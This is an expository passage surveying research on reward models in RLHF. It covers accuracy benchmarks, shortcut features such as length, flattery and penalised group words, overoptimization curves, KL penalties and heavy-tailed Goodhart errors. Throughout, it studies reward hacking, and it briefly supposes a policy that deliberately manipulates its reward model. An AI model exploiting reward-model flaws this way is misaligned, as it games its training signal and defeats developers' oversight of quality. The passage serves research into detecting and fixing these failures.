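Developers care about accuracy mainly because they expect an accurate reward model to produce a better policy. For a long time, few of them checked whether their reward models were accurate or whether accuracy led to better policies. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models from earlier alignment research on a widely used preference dataset, after cleaning its labels with GPT-4. A model based on GPT-J was right on 45% of harmlessness pairs. Another, Beaver-7B, was right on only 25% of one set of helpfulness pairs, so reversing its scores would have made it fairly accurate. The best, Starling-34B, was right on 74% to 80% of pairs, and its scores also tracked human ratings much better than those of the GPT-J model.

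The team then used four reward models of about 7 billion parameters in reinforcement learning. The more accurate ones mostly led to better policies, but on helpfulness, a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better policy than one with 80%. However, the team judged the policies by a reward model score, which is weak evidence of their quality.

To test best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from one language model, selected the one that each of 113 reward models scored highest, and graded the selected responses on seven outside benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to pick better responses, with a correlation of 0.87. Scores in RewardBench 2's factuality domain were the best predictor. RewardBench 2 closely resembles best-of-n sampling, since both consist of picking one response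 from a fixed set.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a more accurate reward model barely helped once accuracy passed a modest threshold. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training, and 60.3 when trained directly on preference pairs without a reward model. Policies trained with closely matched reward models reached about the same level, whether the reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Policies trained with very poor reward models did worse. The team reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the results don't show the effect of further training.

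Some reward models with high benchmark scores did well in best-of-n but much worse in reinforcement learning than their scores suggested. They were mismatched with the policy in one of two ways. Some were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Others were trained on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap for the reward models trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct.

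Malik and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but best-of-16 and PPO use the reward model differently. In best-of-16, the language model stays unchanged and the reward model picks one response per prompt. In PPO, every update changes the responses that the reward model has to score next, so its errors can steer the policy towards text that it scores even less accurately. A reward model that shares the policy's starting point and prompts probably scores these changing responses more reliably. A reward model can also rank responses accurately while giving them scores so similar that the policy learns slowly. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own language model rather than downloading the top reward model itself.

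For personal preferences, the link between accuracy and results is even less certain. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the resulting responses. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. These were higher than for two older benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this weak are little evidence of a link.

### Equal accuracy, different results

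In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with about the same accuracy could still have quite different ratios.

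A simple model shows what accuracy would predict if errors were harmless noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. A response whose proxy reward is 2 points above average then has a gold reward 2d points above average, in expectation, and pairwise accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

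| Pairwise accuracy | Expected gain in gold reward per point of proxy reward |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, higher accuracy means a larger gain, and the gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises. When Wen and colleagues used one of the ten models as the gold reward, their results fit this pattern, with almost no decline under stronger best-of-n selection. When they used another, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. A fall means that the errors are not independent noise of this kind. They may, for example, be larger among the highest-scoring responses, which make up only a small part of an ordinary test set.

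The correlation also depended on the test pairs. It was strongest for best-of-n when accuracy was measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response, and strongest for PPO, which pushes the policy further, when the pairs had a very good and a middling one. Calibration, which matters for reading a score gap as a preference rate, had almost no correlation with the outcome of PPO (0.06). The ten reward models differed only in randomly flipped labels, so results may vary more among reward models with different data and designs.

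In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 published reward models on high school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can stand in for true quality. For each reward model, they drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem and plotted proxy reward and actual correctness as selection became stronger. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the correctness curve. They then built 16 versions of an accuracy test and checked how well each predicted this measure.

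The worst version used the design of the mathematics section in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It paired a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from an early version of GPT-4, and explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimization. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could tell the two apart without checking the mathematics. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step and the incorrect ones came from varied language models, the figure rose to 82%. The best version used three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem, all from varied models, and reached 94%. Rewording one incorrect solution in several styles helped little.

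These percentages are for one of the two policies in the study, and with only 14 reward models and 16 designs, the highest is probably somewhat inflated. The designs that best predicted overoptimization also did not always best predict results after PPO. Still, a test's design can change how well it seems to rank the same reward models, so a weak link between accuracy and results may be partly due to the test.

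### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Even with better pairs, a test set only samples responses that existed when someone assembled it, while optimization searches for the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are far too high.

Suppose a reward model gives an enormous score to one bad type of response, and the starting policy produces that type once in a thousand tries. On pairs drawn from this policy, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect. Best-of-16 sampling selects a response of this type on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 selects one on 63%. Reinforcement learning can make it the usual response. Moving all of the policy's output to this type adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL divergence. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, as in the smaller Llama 2 models, that subtracts only 0.07 from the objective.

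Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy changed with the policy that wrote the summaries. Their reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time on pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback. This rate is modest, but the summaries in such pairs may be closer in quality. In the experiment where heavy optimization made the summaries worse, an earlier reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences, although its weights and its accuracy on the original test pairs had not changed.

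New comparisons between the optimized policy's own responses can reveal such a failure, but the results apply only to the policy at that point, since further training changes the policy again. How soon such a failure appears depends on which features the reward model overvalues, such as length, and how easily the policy can produce them.

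## What do reward models reward besides quality?

Because preference labels don't record why a response won, any feature that is more common among winning responses can raise the score, even if it didn't help them win. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the common shortcuts in reward models.

### How a shortcut gets into the score

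*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) planted a shortcut in an existing preference dataset by putting the same sycophantic phrase in front of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase cannot have influenced the choices, because people had already made them. But if the phrase was added independently to each response, the response with the phrase is the preferred one in 94% of the pairs where only one response has it. A reward model that used no other information would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring responses with the phrase ln 16, or about 2.8 points, higher than those without it.

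Nothing in the loss prevents this. If a feature f has weight w in the score, each training pair changes w in proportion to

(1 − p) × (f in the preferred response − f in the rejected response),

where p is the predicted chance of the recorded choice. The reason for the choice does not appear in the formula.

Length is a harder case than a planted phrase, because longer answers often do contain more useful content. If people cared only about content and a reward model could measure content perfectly, length would add nothing to its predictions and would get a weight of zero. But content is hard to measure, so length is useful as a clue to it. Suppose content and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the reward model measures content with independent noise of variance s². The best linear estimate of content then gives length a weight of

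0.5s² / (0.75 + s²).

The weight on length is 0 without noise, 0.29 when the noise variance s² is 1, and 0.42 when s² is 4. The harder it is to judge content, the more the score depends on length. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same effect. The simulated preferences depended only on content, but a regression on length and an estimate of content gave length a weight of about 0.53.

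A reward model's weight on length makes its predictions more accurate on data like its training data, so an ordinary test set will not reveal it as a fault. It becomes a fault when length changes but content does not, as can happen when a policy is trained to maximize the score.

### Length

Stiennon and colleagues found an early sign of this in their 2020 test with edited summaries. The larger reward model nearly matched people overall, but when an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Part of the effect may be a real taste for fuller summaries, since people also chose the improved version less often when it was shorter. But their rate fell by about 8 points, while the reward model's fell by about 20.

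Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the gain from preference training length could account for. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, first against ordinary reward models and then against a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The target length was between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. As another comparison, they drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

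| Dataset | Reward model | Length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges were language models standing in for human annotators, and they may favor long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses were longer than those from the policy trained on the formula, yet won less often. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Either way, a 58% win rate doesn't show that a reward model conveyed anything about quality beyond length.

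The training data favored length only slightly. The longer response was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, scores correlated with length at an average of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. To find out why, the researchers followed individual pairs through training. The score gap stayed near zero on most pairs, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer response usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs that the reward model got confidently wrong. A small number of easy pairs thus seems to have had a large influence on the reward model.

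Balancing the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often did not solve the problem. The correlation between length and score fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. Having less data may explain some of that loss. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

### Scoring every one-word answer

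Besides length, which is easy to count, a reward model may reward features other than quality that nobody thought to measure. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such features by using ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

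Most of the models gave common words higher scores than rare ones. Positive words are also more common than negative ones, so the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. The effect remained in five of the ten models, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

Some reward models gave very low scores to words for groups of people. In one model, "homosexuals" was near the very bottom, among fragments of computer code. On a website where 12,515 volunteers ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts, "Black people" came around 203rd, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, which would make them a shortcut for detecting harm. In a search for low-scoring answers of several tokens, "Jews" turned up both when the question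 asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst, which is consistent with a penalty on the word itself, regardless of what the answer means.

One-word answers are unlike most reward model training data. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures alongside the names. The low ranks are therefore better evidence that particular words lower the score than of how much they would lower it in a full paragraph.

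### Values inherited from the base model

Two of the ten reward models shared a developer and preference data, but one gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and the other to words such as "freedom". The first was built on Google's Gemma and the second on Meta's Llama. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the base models caused this difference.

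The study used a published list of words that psychologists associate with either agency (individual achievement, as in "success") or communion (relationships, as in "friends"). Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. On average, Llama had about four communion words and two agency words, while Gemma had about five communion words and no agency words. The language models that the reward models were built on showed the same tendencies in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any instruction training.

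To rule out other causes, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The difference between them was largest at the start and shrank during the first third of training. With 77,000 preference pairs, it then stopped shrinking but did not disappear. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then reward models built on Qwen differed from the other two.

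The planted phrase affected the score because responses containing it were preferred in the training data. Inherited values, by contrast, probably persist because few preference pairs bear on whether "love" or "freedom" is the better answer, so training changes these values little. Neither answer is wrong, but the difference between their scores doesn't come from the raters.

### Sound and flawed responses in matching styles

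Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. In the original RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solutions were much shorter. *UNMASK* (2026) reports surface features that predict the right answers in RewardBench 2. In the safety domain, responses that refused with an apology were always correct. In the focus domain, length and formatting were good predictors of incorrect responses.

One solution is to vary style and correctness separately. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) produced each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. When the two responses had the same style, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of the time, scored the correct one higher 74.7% of the time. This rose to 89.0% when the correct response had the more elaborate style and fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than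 chance, when the incorrect one did.

Equal length doesn't remove the problem either. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. For 784 questions on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound response. GPT-5-mini then rewrote it to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the result. The flawed versions were 1% longer on average. The other 419 pairs came from an older benchmark. The table shows how often each of eight reward models scored the sound response higher on the 967 test pairs, both overall and in that model's worst of 13 categories.

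| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Worst category | Flaw in that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answers a different question |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished but faulty |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Necessary caveats removed |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Necessary caveats removed |
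| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |

Five of the eight models scored below 50% in at least one category. Each category has 46 to 134 test pairs, so scores in the 40s may be due to chance, but a score of 21.4% (15 of 70 pairs) is not. Size was a poor predictor of scores, since a 3-billion-parameter model had a higher average than the 20-billion-parameter one.

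GPT-5-mini rewrote all the flawed legal responses, so its writing style might have affected the scores, but style is unlikely to be the main cause. GRM-Llama-3.2, which did badly when the flawed response lacked caveats, scored the sound response higher in 98.6% of pairs in another legal category with the same rewriter.

### Is it an error or a shared taste?

A correlation between length and score is not enough to show that a reward model is wrong. People often do like longer and better formatted answers, and the extra length can contain information they want, so a reward model that gives these answers higher scores may be representing its raters' preferences correctly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two methods for removing the effect of length from reward models. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the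 longer response.

A controlled edit can show whether a higher score reflects people's taste or an error by the reward model. The tester changes one feature of a response while keeping its content, then compares the reward model's scores for the two versions with people's choices between them. If the edited version scores higher, the score reflects people's taste when they also prefer that version, and is an error when they prefer the original.

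Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features, with 100 pairs of responses for each and three human judgments per pair. They tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data. The results differed greatly by feature:

- **Structure**, such as turning prose into a list: the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. In the training data, when only one response was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. This is mostly a shared taste.
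- **Jargon and vagueness**: they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, so reversing the reward models' choices would have matched people better. These are errors.
- **Sycophancy**: the reward models and people chose the more flattering version about equally often, but frequently not in the same pairs. Similar overall rates can therefore hide errors.

The vagueness result comes from questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is nearly always worse, so it may not hold for casual conversation.

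A reward model can agree with human raters and still be wrong about the facts, because raters may also be fooled by a confident wrong answer. Questions with known answers provide another standard. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test five reward models, most of them recent. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding the same admission to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

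Another test measured the effect of length on school mathematics problems, using correct solutions averaging 171 words and versions of the same solutions expanded to 477 words. An older reward model ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more often when the correct solutions were expanded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

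### Making a controlled edit

The edit has to change only the feature being tested, which is difficult when a language model does the rewriting. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 to the score, and the rewriter also fixes typos, which adds 0.5. A rewrite that adds the feature raises the score by 0.7, so the feature's effect looks much too large. A rewrite that removes the feature raises the score by 0.3, so the feature appears to lower the score.

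Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting a response to add the feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both have had their typos fixed, so the difference is 0.2. The method gives the right answer on average if the rewriter makes the same other changes whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the feature.

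The first condition may not always hold. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model judged direct rewrites on a ten-point scale and gave an average of 9.4 to those that added a feature and 8.0 to those that removed one. A tester should therefore read a sample of the rewrites in both directions. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite for their pairs and had people judge the same pairs the reward models scored.

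A developer can run this test before any optimization, since it needs only the reward model, some responses, a rewriter and a few hundred human judgments. The results can also guide repairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs that labeled the version with the unwanted feature as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in benchmark accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes adding carefully chosen ties, which are pairs of about equally good responses that differ in the unwanted feature. Training on these ties pulls the two scores together, which reduces the weight on that feature.

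Both kinds of repair work best when the developer knows which feature to target. But *Reward Bias Substitution* presents evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated shortcuts at once, and warns that suppressing one can redirect optimization towards the others.

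## What happens to quality as a model is optimized for the score?

Training a policy to earn a higher reward model score usually improves its responses at first. With more training, the score keeps rising but quality stops improving and often falls, which is called overoptimization. When this starts depends on the reward model, the amount of preference data and how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

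### The 2020 summarization experiment

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, loosening the KL penalty from one policy to the next. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written.

Light optimization improved the summaries. As the penalty loosened further, labelers chose the policies' summaries less and less often, although the reward model predicted they would choose them more. Eventually, the predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

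The team published samples from a policy about 250 nats from its reference model, whereas best-of-1,000 sampling moves only 5.9 nats from the reference. The policy's summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge for a month began, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It went on to swear about the landlord and ended with a misspelled plea for help. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template.

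The pleas for help may appear because the reward model favors summaries that ask for advice. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts that didn't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one used to produce these samples, scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time. This error does little harm on ordinary summaries, but a policy trained hard enough against such a reward model can put a plea in every summary.

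Older metrics have the same problem. When the team used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, the word-overlap formula, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of labelers to trace the whole curve. They always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained most of their proxies on 90,000 such comparisons. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. To make the results comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1.

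Two formulas fit the average gold reward R well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. Both have to be estimated for each proxy and method. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Gold reward peaks there at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25.

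| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples per prompt, n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

In this example, six samples per prompt give almost two thirds of the largest possible gain. Going from 150 samples to 1,400 adds only 0.05, and increasing to 22,000 loses it again. Best-of-n would need an impractically large number of samples to lose all of its gains.

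Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since every training step can move the policy further. Its formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, the peak is at about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 0.90, and the gain falls to zero by about 148 nats. The formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, but the alternatives the team tried fit worse.

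The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt. When they then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, the formula predicted the new results well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, so the curves measure how far a proxy departs from a better reward model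 rather than from actual answer quality.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size well enough, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by making the gains erode more slowly.

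More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through a dataset gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much higher gold reward. The team found no simple formula for the effect of data.

The policy's size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

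A recent experiment suggests that larger policies can reach the peak in fewer steps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Instead of a scalar reward model, they used a language model as a judge that picked the better of two stories. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL divergence rather than by steps.

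Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges generally led to better stories, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. From peak to end, gold ratings fell by an average of 60 Elo points with judges that answered directly and 130 with judges that reasoned first, although the reasoning judges had been more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's story to the final policy's about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. The gold judge also answered directly, so it may share some preferences with the direct judges. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge and showed no clear preference for either kind.

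KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to decline at a higher KL. Best-of-n picks from the starting policy's own samples, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step changes the policy left by the previous step, and some changes increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

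Best-of-n and PPO look more alike when they are compared at the same proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers judged summaries from the two methods about equally good when their average scores were the same. In Gao and colleagues' runs, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher.

### What a KL penalty can do

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' runs, policies that had moved equally far from their starting point had the same gold reward, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalized policies had a higher proxy reward at that distance, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. The team warned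 that this result might depend heavily on training settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1, and used a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Measured against gpt-oss-120b, the resulting policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every weight.

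If a penalty works like early stopping, it helps a policy that would otherwise go past its peak and holds back one that hasn't reached it. Raychev and colleagues saw the second effect. When they lowered the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.002, which let the policy move further from its reference model, the highest gold rating rose from about 360 to about 1,120 Elo points. The tightly constrained policies had stopped well short of the quality that training with the judge could produce. A developer can't tell from the proxy reward which side of the peak a policy is on, because the proxy reward rises on both sides.

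*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a KL penalty limits the policy's search for high scores but does not correct the errors in those scores. It also notes that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty. Its examples come from reasoning training, including one run with rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence about policies trained against learned reward models.

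The choice of reference model may matter more than the strength of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which weakening the penalty in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and replacing the reference model with the current policy at each stage worked better still. The paper attributes the further improvement to the resets keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

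Developers can also improve the reward model itself, for instance by combining several in an ensemble or by collecting fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

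k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With β at 0.2 and d at 4.5, four rounds would add about 1.2, more than doubling the peak in the earlier example. The team didn't test this prediction, and it must fail when k is large, since the extra term would otherwise grow forever.

### Why the two scores part

Selecting on any noisy measurement produces some of the gap between proxy and gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is P = Q + Z, where Q is quality and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. Among responses with a proxy reward of 2, Q and Z each contribute 1 on average because they have the same distribution, so a proxy gain of 2 predicts a true gain of 1.

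The same regression effect makes the top scorers on one exam do less well, on average, on a second. If the variances differ, the fraction is quality's share of the total variance instead of one half. That share is always positive, so noise of this kind shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it.

In the same model, d is a natural unit because proxy reward and quality both rise in proportion to it. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution with variance v by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2v) nats, so a limit of K nats allows a shift of up to √(2vK). If Q and Z each have a variance of 1, then v is 2 and the proxy reward rises by 2√K, or 2d. Quality rises by half as much, or d, which is a straight line with α = 1 and β = 0 in Gao and colleagues' formulas. Optimizing quality directly would raise it by about 1.41d, so noise removes 29% of the possible gain at every distance.

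Quality declines only if the reward model's errors get systematically worse as the policy changes. Suppose the answers in the training data are 50 to 200 words long, and each extra 100 words adds 1 point of quality. The reward model learns to add 1 point per 100 words, which is correct for all of these answers. But quality rises only up to 300 words, then falls by 1 point for each further 100. When the policy's answers grow from 200 words to 300, proxy reward and quality both rise by 1 point. At 500 words, the proxy reward is 3 points higher than at 200 words, and quality is 1 point lower.

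Gao and colleagues described these mechanisms using a taxonomy of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Selecting for noise is the regressional effect, and failure outside the familiar range, as with the 500-word answers, is the extremal effect. The team attributed the decline in gold reward mainly to the extremal effect. They also took the fall in β with reward model size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. Both claims are interpretations of the curves, and the team didn't test either one separately.

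The causal effect arises when a feature, such as length, correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Like noise, such a feature makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but doesn't necessarily make it fall. The adversarial effect would require a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model. The team considered its 2022 models too weak for that and warned that its formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

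A theoretical result suggests that this kind of peak is very general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under certain conditions, that weak enough optimization of an imperfect proxy improves on the starting policy. The paper calls this benefit "Goldilocks' law". It also proves that a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal.

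### When a few errors are enormous

The regression argument assumed normally distributed noise, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proved that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy answers nearly every prompt as before and, very rarely, gives a response with an enormous score. For example, if the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t³, the reference model gives a response overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand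 responses has an average score more than 1 point higher, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats, and its other 999 responses are no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because the policy barely moves from the original model. However, they proved only that such policies exist, and training may never produce one. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the best policy's quality grow without bound.

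The researchers tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models. Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. So did a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling scored highest. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but a better search might have found higher scores.

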